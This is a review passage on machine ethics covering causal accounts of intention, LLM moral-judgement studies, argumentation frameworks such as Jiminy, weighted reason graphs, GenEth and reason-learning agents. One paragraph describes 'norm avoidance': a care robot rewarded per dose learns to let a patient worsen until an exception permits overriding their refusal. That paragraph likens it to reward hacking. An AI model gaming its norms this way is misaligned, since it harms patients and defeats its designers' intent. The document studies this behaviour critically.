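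A causal definition of intention may make this easier. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains, Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it anyway would have removed the agent's reason to prefer its choice. In the footbridge case, if the man's death on the track were guaranteed, the five would be safe and the bystander would have no reason to push him, so the death is intended. In the switch case, guaranteeing the one person's death would not save the five, so the bystander would still throw the switch, and the death is not intended.

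This definition also handles the case of the two men. If the first man's death were guaranteed, the bystander would do better not to push, because the second man would then live. The first death is therefore intended, and condition 2 forbids the push even where the but-for version of condition 4 does not. Applying the definition still requires knowing what the agent would prefer in situations that did not arise, but one can test this by changing the situation and observing what the agent does.

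### What people and language models judge

Researchers have also used causal graphs to study judgements. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and recorded factors such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable. They classed people's answers to the 62 moral stories as yes, no or ambiguous. Of the models they tested, GPT-4 came closest to people's answers, but it matched them on only 41.9% of the stories. The models also weighted the factors differently from people.

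A year later, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, generating dilemmas from graphs. Their template varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting. GPT-4 filled in the details. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents can't use it during the work. In the unavoidable version, the city would have closed the park anyway, and in the omission version, Noor doesn't stop a colleague from doing the work. Applying the eight combinations of these variables to 50 scenarios gave 400 items.

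The researchers showed 80 of these items, from ten scenarios with mild harms, to 100 people. Each person rated 16 items for how permissible the action was and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the differences in average ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
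| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to prevent | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged a harm less permissible when it was a means, as double effect predicts, but the difference was small. Whether the harm was avoidable mattered more, a factor that HERA's but-for test also captures. Fränken and colleagues had predicted that people would judge acting more harshly than failing to prevent harm, but they report no clear effect. The interval for permissibility lies slightly on the opposite side of zero from their prediction. They suggest that the colleague in the omission stories may have changed how people saw the case.

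GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both since superseded, showed the same pattern for means and avoidability and no clear effect of acting. However, GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when writing the items. It could not reliably produce both versions of a story together, so the researchers generated them separately.

Later studies found the trolley distinction in other models. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models judged the switch and footbridge cases differently, much as people do. This is weak evidence that they consider whether harm is used as a means, because both cases are famous and the training data must contain the usual verdicts many times. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 90 dilemmas, including medical and lifeboat cases. Nine put avoiding direct personal harm before reducing total harm unless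 told otherwise. All ten responded to an explicit ranking of rules, but several did not follow it consistently. The largest model had 26 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, also uses causal notation, writing a psychological theory of how people judge as structural equations. In this theory, people see every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. Cases with more people have to be reduced to one such pair or treated one pair at a time, so the theory's graph is simpler than the one HERA would use for a trolley problem.

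The newest evidence on action and inaction suggests the opposite of the 2024 result. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions with opposite defaults. In one version, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if the agent says so, and in the other the friend will do it unless the agent objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so it must be favouring inaction rather than either outcome. The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, with an average of about 30%. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the average fell to about 17% on a random sample of their full set.

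HERA is designed to treat inaction differently from action. Lindner and colleagues model refraining as an action with no direct consequences, so the principle of double effect does not determine whether refraining is permissible. In the switch case, the principle can show that a HERA robot may save the five, but not that standing by would be wrong.

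## Graphs of reasons and arguments

Unlike causal graphs, which show what leads to what, some graphs show what counts for or against a conclusion. In an *argumentation framework*, the nodes are arguments, and an arrow means that one argument attacks another. In a *normative graph*, the nodes are weighted reasons and facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel those reasons. The main difference is that an outweighed reason in a normative graph keeps its weight, as Ross thought it should, whereas a program using an argumentation framework either accepts an argument or doesn't.

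### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. Each consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Whether an argument is accepted depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on its content.

Suppose that in Ross's promise case an ambulance has already reached the stranger. There are then three arguments:

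- **A:** An ambulance crew is treating the stranger, who needs no further help.
- **B:** The agent should stop, because the stranger needs help.
- **C:** The agent should keep the appointment, because they promised to.

B and C attack each other because there is no time for both, and A attacks B. A program can work out what to accept as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. Here that is A.
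2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. A attacks B, so B is out.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all out. The only attacker of C is B, so C is in.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The result, {A, C}, is the *grounded extension*. An extension is a set of arguments that a person could reasonably accept together. The ambulance is unrelated to the promise, but its arrival removes the only objection to keeping it.

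*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the definitions behind this procedure. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members, and a complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains. In the example, {A, C} is the only complete extension. The empty set doesn't qualify because it defends A, which has no attackers, but doesn't contain it. {A} doesn't qualify because it defends C but doesn't contain it.

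If no ambulance has come, only B and C remain. They attack each other, so step 1 accepts neither and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {B} and {C}. Standard deontic logic would derive a contradiction from two conflicting duties, while this framework gives two separate answers. It provides no way to choose between them, because attacks have no strength. A designer who thinks the injury matters more has to delete the arrow from C to B.

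### The Jiminy advisor

Liao and colleagues' advisor, Jiminy, uses argumentation to settle disagreements among a machine's stakeholders, such as its owner, its manufacturer and the law. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and Jiminy builds arguments from them when a morally sensitive situation comes up.

In the 2019 version, a smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Marijuana possession is illegal where the family lives. The home's options are to do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

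| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, and once they know, don't call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | The law | A minor is smoking marijuana, which is illegal, so call the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do good to customers, so don't report them to the police | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | The child | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, one can't infer that it is illegal | None |
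| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

The arguments attack each other in three ways. A and C *rebut* B, and B rebuts them, because their conclusions are incompatible. D *undercuts* B by attacking the step from "a minor is smoking" to "this is illegal", without contradicting either statement. E *undermines* D by contradicting its assumption about the medical purpose. Since nothing attacks E, D is rejected, which leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}.

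To choose between them, the house compares the values in each set, using a ranking that Liao and colleagues assume somebody has supplied. From highest to lowest, it is: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. With this ranking, the "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set. The set with legality wins, so the house calls the police. The "elitist" principle amounts to comparing the lowest value in each set, which is health in both, so the sets tie.

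The name "democratic" is misleading here because, when the ranking is a single list, the principle amounts to comparing the top value in each set. Legality therefore outweighs responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the good of consumers combined. The graph shows who disagrees with whom and why the medical excuse fails, but the decision to call the police comes from the ranking and the choice of principle.

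The later version, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe, postpones any ranking until other methods have failed. It has three stages:

1. The advisor puts the arguments that each stakeholder can build alone into one graph and checks whether the conflict disappears.
2. If not, it pools the norms, so that it can build arguments from norms that different stakeholders supplied.
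3. If a conflict still remains, it applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context.

The running example is a smart speaker that records its users and has picked up signs of a plan that could kill many people. The stakeholders supply these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | The speaker should comply with the law. A firm doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR. |
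| The user | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it. |
| The manufacturer | On detecting such a danger, the speaker should collect data without permission. A firm registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

The last of these is a *constitutive* norm, which classifies something instead of requiring anything. Liao and colleagues keep disputes about classification separate from disputes about action. Two stakeholders who disagree over whether a remark counts as blasphemy have a "normative conflict", which becomes a moral dilemma only if they draw incompatible conclusions about what to do.

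Liao and colleagues also list which conclusions conflict, and in which direction. If one draws the attacks from that list, the first stage ends with two preferred extensions, one in which the speaker protects privacy and one in which it collects data without permission and reports the danger.

The second stage adds an argument that no stakeholder could build alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the firm does business in Norway, and the legal norm then requires the firm to comply with the GDPR. This argument attacks collecting data without permission. This creates another preferred extension, in which the speaker obeys the law, complies with the GDPR and reports the danger. Pooling the norms therefore increases the number of candidate answers from two to three, although the new one may be the most attractive.

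If a rule for the third stage puts legal norms first when lives are at risk, the arguments for privacy and for unauthorised collection no longer defeat the legal arguments, and only the new extension remains.

The outcome also depends on the list of conflicts, which includes one between complying with the law and protecting privacy. Treating these as incompatible is odd, since the GDPR is itself a privacy law. If a designer removed this conflict, the remaining attacks would favour protecting privacy over reporting the danger. Listing the conflicts therefore involves as much moral judgement as ranking the stakeholders.

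Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders have to predict the sensitive situations, and compare this to legislation, which people amend when a new threat appears. However, their approach lets the advisor explain its answers. It can state that it accepted an argument because it had rejected every argument that attacked it, then give the argument that defeated each of those, and so on back to the facts.

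### Hal, Carla and the insulin

One of the best-known test cases for these graphs comes from a legal debate. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. While Carla, another diabetic, is out, he enters her house and uses some of her insulin to save his life. Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate her. Christie objected that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. He concluded that Hal owes nothing even when he can pay.

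*Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* represents the dispute as a graph in which each argument promotes a value. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The argument that Hal may save himself promotes life, and the objection that the insulin belongs to Carla promotes property. An audience that ranks life above property can therefore accept that Hal was justified.

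Another objection is that Hal endangers Carla's life by using up her insulin. This objection is also based on the value of life, so no ranking of life and property can defeat it. It needs the counterargument that Hal will replace the insulin. Hal may therefore take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. If Carla is a pharmacist instead of a diabetic, her life is not in danger and the objection does not apply.

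In 2016, the computer scientist Marek Sergot criticised a later argumentation model of this case by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon. According to Dyoub and colleagues, he thought the representation did not work well or scale. His alternative, which he implemented in answer set programming, uses defeasible conditional imperatives, which are defeasible rules whose conclusions are commands.

The number of possible attacks could become a problem as arguments are added. Five arguments allow 20 possible attacks between different arguments, and fifty allow 2,450. Anyone drawing the graph by hand has to consider all of them, and again for each version of the case, such as one where Hal is poor or Carla has plenty of insulin. With imperatives, a designer might instead write "do not take what belongs to others", "take what you need to stay alive" and "do not endanger the owner's life", each stronger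 than the one before. The designer could then make Carla a pharmacist by changing a fact, without rewriting the rules.

However, a program can also generate an argumentation graph from rules, as Jiminy does. *Prioritised Default Logic as Rational Argumentation*, by Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, proves that Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic, an established system of ranked defeasible rules, reaches the same conclusions as a suitable argumentation framework. The proof does not cover Sergot's imperatives, but it suggests that his objection applies more to graphs drawn by hand than to argumentation as such. A generated graph may still be too large to compute with or to read.

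Neither representation includes how likely anyone is to die. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) adds invented probabilities to the case. Each hour that Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying, and his own supply arrives after two hours, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Taking it raises Hal's chance of survival from 16% to 75% and reduces the expected number of deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but it exposes Carla to a 25% risk of death. If that risk were 1%, many people would judge the case differently, yet the argument "Hal endangers Carla's life" would have the same place in the graph.

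### Reasons with weights

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit assign numerical weights to reasons. They start from a view of morality shared by many philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz. On this view, a *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action and has some weight. An action's deontic status depends on how these reasons balance.

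The picture is neutral between moral theories, which differ mainly in the facts they count as reasons. An act utilitarian counts only an act's consequences, whereas a follower of Ross also counts other facts, such as promises.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a reason's weight depends on context. Extreme atomists think that it never does, while extreme holists think that a fact can favour an action in one situation and count against it in another. Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position. Every reason has a default weight, and its final weight differs from the default only if some other fact changes it:

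- An **amplifier** increases the weight of a reason.
- An **attenuator** reduces it.
- An **undercutter** reduces it to zero.

None of these facts is itself a reason for or against anything. A promise to meet a friend is still a reason to go even when other reasons outweigh it, but if the friend cancels the meeting, that undercuts the promise, so the promise is no longer a reason to go.

A reason is a tuple (p, c, w, r+) or (p, c, w, r−), in which the fact p counts for or against the option c with default weight w. Modifiers (amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters) have the same form, except that c is another consideration. That consideration can itself be a modifier, so one fact may weaken an undercutter. A normative graph consists of a finite set of options and a set of these tuples. Alcaraz and colleagues require the graph to be finite and acyclic, which lets a program start from the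 considerations that nothing modifies and work towards the options.

They offer four ways to calculate a final weight. In the table, w is the default weight, S⁺ is the sum of the final weights of a reason's amplifiers, and S⁻ is the same sum for its attenuators. The example is a reason of weight 3 with two amplifiers of weight 2 and one attenuator of weight 1.

| Function | Final weight if there is no active undercutter | Example |
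|---|---|---|
| Additive | w + S⁺ − S⁻, or 0 if this is negative | 6 |
| Multiplicative | w, times (1 + weight) for each amplifier, divided by (1 + weight) for each attenuator | 13.5 |
| Mixed 1 | w × (1 + S⁺) / (1 + S⁻) | 7.5 |
| Mixed 2 | w × (1 + S⁺ − S⁻), or w / (1 + S⁻ − S⁺) if S⁻ is larger | 12 |

Under all four functions, an undercutter with any positive final weight reduces the reason's weight to zero. An attenuator can do this only under the additive function, because the other three divide the weight and so never reduce it to zero.

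The program then adds up the final weights of the reasons for each option, as in the first graph of the promise case, but also subtracts the weights of the reasons against it. If several options tie for the highest total, all of them are permitted; otherwise, the option with the highest total is required. At least one option always has the highest total, so the graph can never produce a dilemma.

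### A piece of cake

Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate the model with a family scene. Your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. You are on a video call with her, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. You and your niece would both enjoy the cake. Earlier today your niece stole a toy from another child, but she sincerely regrets it. When your mother sees the niece's hungry look, she releases you from the promise. You can eat the cake or give it to your niece.

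| Fact | Role | Default weight | Final weight (additive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat it | Reason for eating | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason for eating | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason for giving | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Reason for giving | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Reason against giving | 3 | 1 |
| She regrets the theft | Attenuator of the theft | 2 | 2 |
| Your mother releases you | Undercutter of the promise | 3 | 3 |

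Nothing modifies the regret or the release, so they keep their default weights. The regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and the release reduces the weight of the promise from 2 to 0. Eating the cake scores 0 + 2 = 2 and giving it to your niece scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you are required to give it to her. The other three functions also reduce the weight of the theft to 1, so they produce the same scores.

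The same graph covers simpler versions of the case, which a program gets by deleting facts:

| Version | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 4 | Giving is required |
| Your mother does not release you | 4 | 4 | Either is permitted |
| Your niece feels no regret | 2 | 2 | Either is permitted |
| No release and no regret | 4 | 2 | Eating is required |
| Your niece is not hungry | 2 | 1 | Eating is required |

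If your mother does not release you, the promise keeps its weight of 2 and the options tie at 4. If the promise weighed 2.1, you would be required to eat the cake in front of a hungry child, and if it weighed 1.9, you would be required to break your word. Few people would claim to know the weight of a promise to one decimal place, so a designer might prefer to treat near-ties as ties, but the definition does not allow for this.

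### Learning the weights from cases

To avoid setting the weights by hand, Alcaraz and colleagues assume that experts supply the graph's nodes and arrows along with a set of cases in which the permissible options are known. A *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection, then looks for weights that fit the cases:

1. It starts with ten candidate solutions. Each is a list of weights between 0 and 5, one for every consideration, and all of them begin at 2.5.
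2. It scores each candidate by the number of training cases in which its weights give exactly the right set of permissible options.
3. It tends to keep the candidates with the highest scores.
4. It replaces 40% of the population with new candidates, each combining the first part of one parent's list with the last part of another's.
5. It changes one randomly chosen weight in a candidate to a random value.

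Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to 100 times. The data came from large random graphs with five options. The researchers gave each graph known weights, generated 500 smaller cases from it, calculated the verdicts and then hid the weights. They trained the algorithm on 200 of these cases and tested it on the other 300.

With 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right verdict in about 90% of test cases, averaged over 20 runs. With 100 considerations, accuracy was still well above 80%, although 200 cases are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of considerations.

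The choice of function had little effect on accuracy. When the same function was used to generate the data and to learn from them, accuracy ranged from 90.3% for the additive function to 94.7% for the first mixed one. When the functions differed, it ranged from 92.7% to 95.7%. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A designer who picks the wrong function may therefore lose little accuracy, at least on graphs of this kind.

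The algorithm can reach accurate verdicts without finding the original weights. Under the additive function, doubling every weight leaves every verdict the same. The cake cases also do not determine whether your mother's release weighs 3 or 0.3, because any positive weight cancels the promise. This matters for transparency, one of the model's selling points. A person can see that the program gave a promise a weight of 2, but other weights might have fitted the cases equally well.

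### What the structure contributes

Alcaraz and colleagues also tried skipping the learning and giving every consideration a weight of 2.5. Over 1,000 runs, the verdict was right in 62.0% of cases with the additive function and in 69.1%, 72.6% and 72.5% with the other three. They estimated that good weights contribute 30 to 40 percentage points, roughly the gap between these scores and 100%. The learned weights raised the scores by 22 to 28 points.

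The cake example shows how equal weights can do so well. If all seven considerations weigh 2.5, the verdicts for the first four versions in the table above stay the same. Only the verdict for the version in which the niece is not hungry changes, from a requirement to eat the cake to a tie. The arrows already record that the release cancels the promise and that regret excuses the theft, which is enough to determine the verdict in most versions.

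Equal weights fail when one serious reason opposes one trivial reason. In Ross's promise case, keeping the appointment and rescuing the stranger would tie, so the agent could walk past the stranger. An average over random cases treats such mistakes like any others, although people would mind them most.

In another experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues corrupted the training data by replacing each case's correct set of options with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Accuracy on the clean test cases barely changed. Even at 40%, it was 90.6% for the additive function and over 94% for the two mixed ones. They suspected that the graph's structure was responsible, so they ran the equal-weight experiment.

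The kind of noise probably matters too. Five options form 31 non-empty sets, so a candidate will rarely match a random set. Corrupted cases therefore lower every candidate's score by about the same amount, and the candidate that best fits the remaining cases still has the highest score. This result shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not that it tolerates the systematic ones human judges can make. If a panel of doctors consistently gave too little weight to patients' wishes, the algorithm would learn to do the same.

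The experiments used only random graphs and synthetic verdicts. They show that a program can learn to predict moral verdicts from a few hundred cases if the verdicts come from weighing reasons in this way and somebody has already drawn the right graph. They do not test whether people's verdicts are formed this way. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the framework is not ready for real use and that they have not tested it on real data. They are optimistic about getting the graphs from professional ethicists, but the equal-weight result means that the ethicists' graphs would already determine most of the verdicts.

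The structure is also the model's main advantage over GenEth, an earlier program that learns principles from judged dilemmas but has only one type of consideration. However, what GenEth learns can be written as a principle, which is not possible with a list of weights.

### Do reasons add up?

The program adds the weights of separate reasons, but some philosophers doubt that reasons combine this way. Alcaraz and colleagues cite Keeling (2023) as a critic of adding and Chris Tucker and Ralph Wedgwood as defenders.

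Adding up reasons can count the same benefit twice if the reasons overlap. The niece's hunger and the pleasure she would get from the cake count as 3 + 2 = 5 in favour of giving it to her, but part of that pleasure would be relief from hunger. If her pleasure adds nothing once her hunger has been counted, giving scores 3 − 1 = 2, the options tie, and it is permissible to eat the cake yourself.

A designer can represent this correction in the model by adding a tuple in which her hunger attenuates the weight of her pleasure, while hunger also remains a reason in its own right. But the designer has to notice every overlapping pair of reasons and add a tuple for each, and once many reasons interact, a reason's default weight is a poor predictor of what it will contribute in a given case. Alcaraz and colleagues chose the sum because it was the simplest option, and they note that a designer could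 substitute another rule.

John Horty's logic of reasons ranks reasons instead of assigning them numbers, so it has no natural way to represent several weaker reasons together outweighing a stronger one. Without your mother's release, for example, the promise and your own pleasure together outweigh the niece's hunger by 4 to 3, although hunger is the strongest of the three. Some philosophers have proposed models based on probability or decision theory, partly to handle combined reasons, but Alcaraz and colleagues argue that these models have no explicit way to represent undercutters and modifiers.

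### Weighted arguments at the bedside

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) adds weights to *assumption-based argumentation*, in which a program derives arguments from fixed rules and from assumptions that other arguments can attack. Here the assumptions are ethical principles. The weights are attached to the facts of the case, because Baldi and colleagues do not want to fix in advance how much each principle matters.

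In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The assumptions are that the robot respects autonomy and that it acts beneficently. The rules work like this:

- If the patient is at risk and the robot acts beneficently, it gives the medicine.
- If the patient refuses and the robot respects autonomy, it does not give the medicine.
- Giving medicine to a patient who refuses it contradicts respect for autonomy.
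- Withholding medicine from a patient at risk contradicts beneficence.

Without weights, the graph has two stable extensions, meaning conflict-free sets that attack everything outside them. One contains beneficence and the other contains autonomy. If the patient does not refuse, a single extension contains both principles, and the robot gives the medicine.

Another program adds weights by rating the patient's condition. The risk of going without the medicine gets a 7 and the refusal gets a 9. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, so the attacks in both directions have strength 7. The user can set an *inconsistency budget*, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a certain strength. A budget of 7 or more adds an extension that contains both principles and supports both giving and withholding the medicine. The robot cannot do both, but the extension shows the user how much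 conflict they would have to tolerate to keep both principles.

Giving the medicine has a weight of 7 in every extension that supports giving it, and withholding it has a weight of 9 in every extension that supports withholding. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the system slightly recommends respecting the refusal, and leave the final decision to a human.

This recommendation depends on comparing a score for how dangerous it is to skip the medicine with a score for how firmly the patient objects, which are different things. Ranking a 9 for refusal above a 7 for risk assumes that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other. That gives autonomy and beneficence equal importance, which is itself a weighting of the principles.

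The patient also has reduced mental capacity. The rating program uses this to raise the risk, but it leaves the refusal at full strength. In medical ethics, reduced capacity is normally a reason to give a refusal less weight. In a normative graph, it would be an attenuator. An attenuator of 3 would lower the refusal from 9 to 6 under the additive function and reverse the recommendation. A designer could represent this in the weighted framework by lowering the refusal's weight beforehand, but the graph would then not include the argument for doing so.

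### Advisors for learning agents

All these systems choose among options that somebody has listed. A robot that learns by trial and error also needs guidance while it works out what to do. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* that designers should not provide this guidance by adjusting the robot's rewards.

In an example from Baum and colleagues, a hospital robot serves three patients and has to recharge at a station. It is in a patient's room and has enough power to resuscitate them, but would then be unable to get back to the charger. If several emergencies are likely later, leaving to recharge may have a higher expected benefit than saving the patient. Some ethicists would call leaving wrong. Baum and colleagues add that even those who disagree have a reason not to build a robot that would leave, since people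 who saw it do so would not trust it. They propose ranked principles that rule out some options whatever the expected benefit, and use formal argumentation both to apply the principles and to explain the robot's choice.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) applies this division of labour to reinforcement learning. Pinocchio is the learning agent, which will do anything that earns a reward, and Jiminy is the advisor. The thesis builds on two earlier designs. In one, the agent learns a policy that puts compliance with norms before its main task. In the other, judges assess each action against moral values, and the system combines their assessment with the agent's ordinary reward. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors use argumentation graphs to decide whether a norm applies in the current context, and the agent learns to take their judgements into account.

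The graphs are useful here because they can represent exceptions to norms, and exceptions to those exceptions. One reason can make a norm inapplicable and another can reinstate it, just as the ambulance reinstated the argument for keeping the promise. Alcaraz acknowledges that writing the reasons by hand would limit the system to small problems, and the thesis includes an algorithm that extracts arguments and attacks from data. If the algorithm works on realistic norms, it would answer much of Sergot's complaint about scale, although the extracted reasons would reflect whatever behaviour the data recorded.

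Exceptions also give a learning agent an opportunity to cheat. Suppose a care robot may override a patient's refusal only when the risk is high, and earns a reward for every dose it delivers. It could learn to wait until the patient's condition gets bad enough for the exception to apply, then deliver the dose without violating any norm. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The thesis proposes ways to reduce it during training. A correct argumentation graph would not prevent it, because in this example the advisor's verdict at each moment is right, and the fault lies in the robot letting the patient get worse so that the exception would apply.

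## Ethical judgement learned from cases and text

The genetic algorithm that found weights for normative graphs needed someone to draw the graph first. Other learning systems need less from their designers. In some, ethicists score each case on a short list of features, and the program finds a rule that fits the scores. Others learn from one correction at a time, or from sentences that people say to them. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes.

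### GenEth

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who had helped write the utilitarian program Jeremy, later came to think that principles should be drawn from cases on which ethicists agree. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that finds such principles. The program had two predecessors, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for reminding patients to take their medication. Dyoub and colleagues explain that all three programs learn a single relation, supersedes(A1, A2), which holds when action A1 is preferable to action A2.

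The main example is a car whose software can take control from the driver. An ethicist judges each case by five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The ethicist scores how far taking control and leaving it with the driver would each satisfy or violate these duties, and decides which action is preferable. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from those of the better one.

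| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to a hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
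| 5. The driver is going far too fast for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Reversing the signs of a case gives a negative case, in which the first action is the worse one. A principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets minimums for some of the differences. One action is preferable to another if it meets every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth uses inductive logic programming to find clauses that cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. With the first two cases, it works like this:

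1. The program sets every minimum to the lowest possible value, so the principle covers everything.
2. To exclude the negative of case 1, which has −2 for autonomy, it raises the minimum for autonomy to −1.
3. Case 2 doesn't fit, because the better action has −2 for autonomy. Its negative, with +2, wrongly passes.
4. The program adds a minimum of −1 for lane to the clause, which excludes the negative of case 2. It then writes a second clause, "at least 1 better on lane", to cover the weaving driver.

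All six cases together produce five clauses. An action is preferable if any of these is true:

- It is at least 1 better on lane.
- It is at least 1 better on collision.
- It is at least 1 better on harm.
- It is at least 1 better on speed and no more than 1 worse on harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

This principle fits every training case but fails on an obvious new one. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, while the software would stay in the lane and hit the pedestrian. Taking control is 2 better on lane and 4 worse on harm, so it satisfies the first clause. Leaving control with the driver satisfies the third. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which amounts to a tie. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and this one would force the program to add another minimum to the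 first clause, such as "no more than 3 worse on harm".

They chose clauses over weights because they had proved in earlier work that a weighted sum can't capture every relation between duties. But the six driving cases don't require clauses. If lane and harm have a weight of 2 and the other duties a weight of 1, a weighted sum gives the right verdict in all six, and it also favours the swerve by −4 + 2 + 8 = 6. The swerve result is partly luck, because a weight of 10 for lane would also fit the six cases but would favour hitting the pedestrian. Six cases are too few to determine the principle's form or content.

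To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four domains: driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

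A feature in GenEth cannot change the force of another feature the way an undercutter does in a normative graph. In the cake example, the mother's release cancels the promise. A GenEth user would have to score the promise as 0 from the start, and the principle would not represent the release. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability similarly, calling them "meta-features" and leaving them to whatever part of the system sets the scores.

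GenEth also needs consistent data. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to change a verdict, find a feature that only one of the cases has, or score a feature differently because it is stronger in one case. This is useful when the contradiction reveals something the ethicist had overlooked. But GenEth can't disregard a verdict as a mistake, whereas the algorithm for normative graphs tolerates random errors in its training cases.

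### Reasons learned from correction

An agent can also learn which facts are reasons, without scores for how much of each feature is present. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built such an agent in a simulated world, where it has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the agent could push them off, and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them.

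The agent's moral knowledge consists of defeasible rules and a ranking of them, following John Horty's logic of reasons. It learns both from a *moral judge*, which could be a person or a group but was a rule-based program in the experiments:

1. The agent notes the morally relevant facts, for example that someone is in the water and someone is on the bridge.
2. It applies the rules it has learned. If two obligations conflict and it has no ranking for them, it picks one at random.
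3. If the judge objects to what the agent does, it returns the obligation that the agent should have met and the fact that is the reason for it.
4. The agent adds the rule "if this fact holds, meet this obligation", unless it already has it, and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on.

A correction therefore includes a reason as well as a verdict. GenEth's ethicists have to score every relevant feature of a case, but this judge only has to name the one the agent missed.

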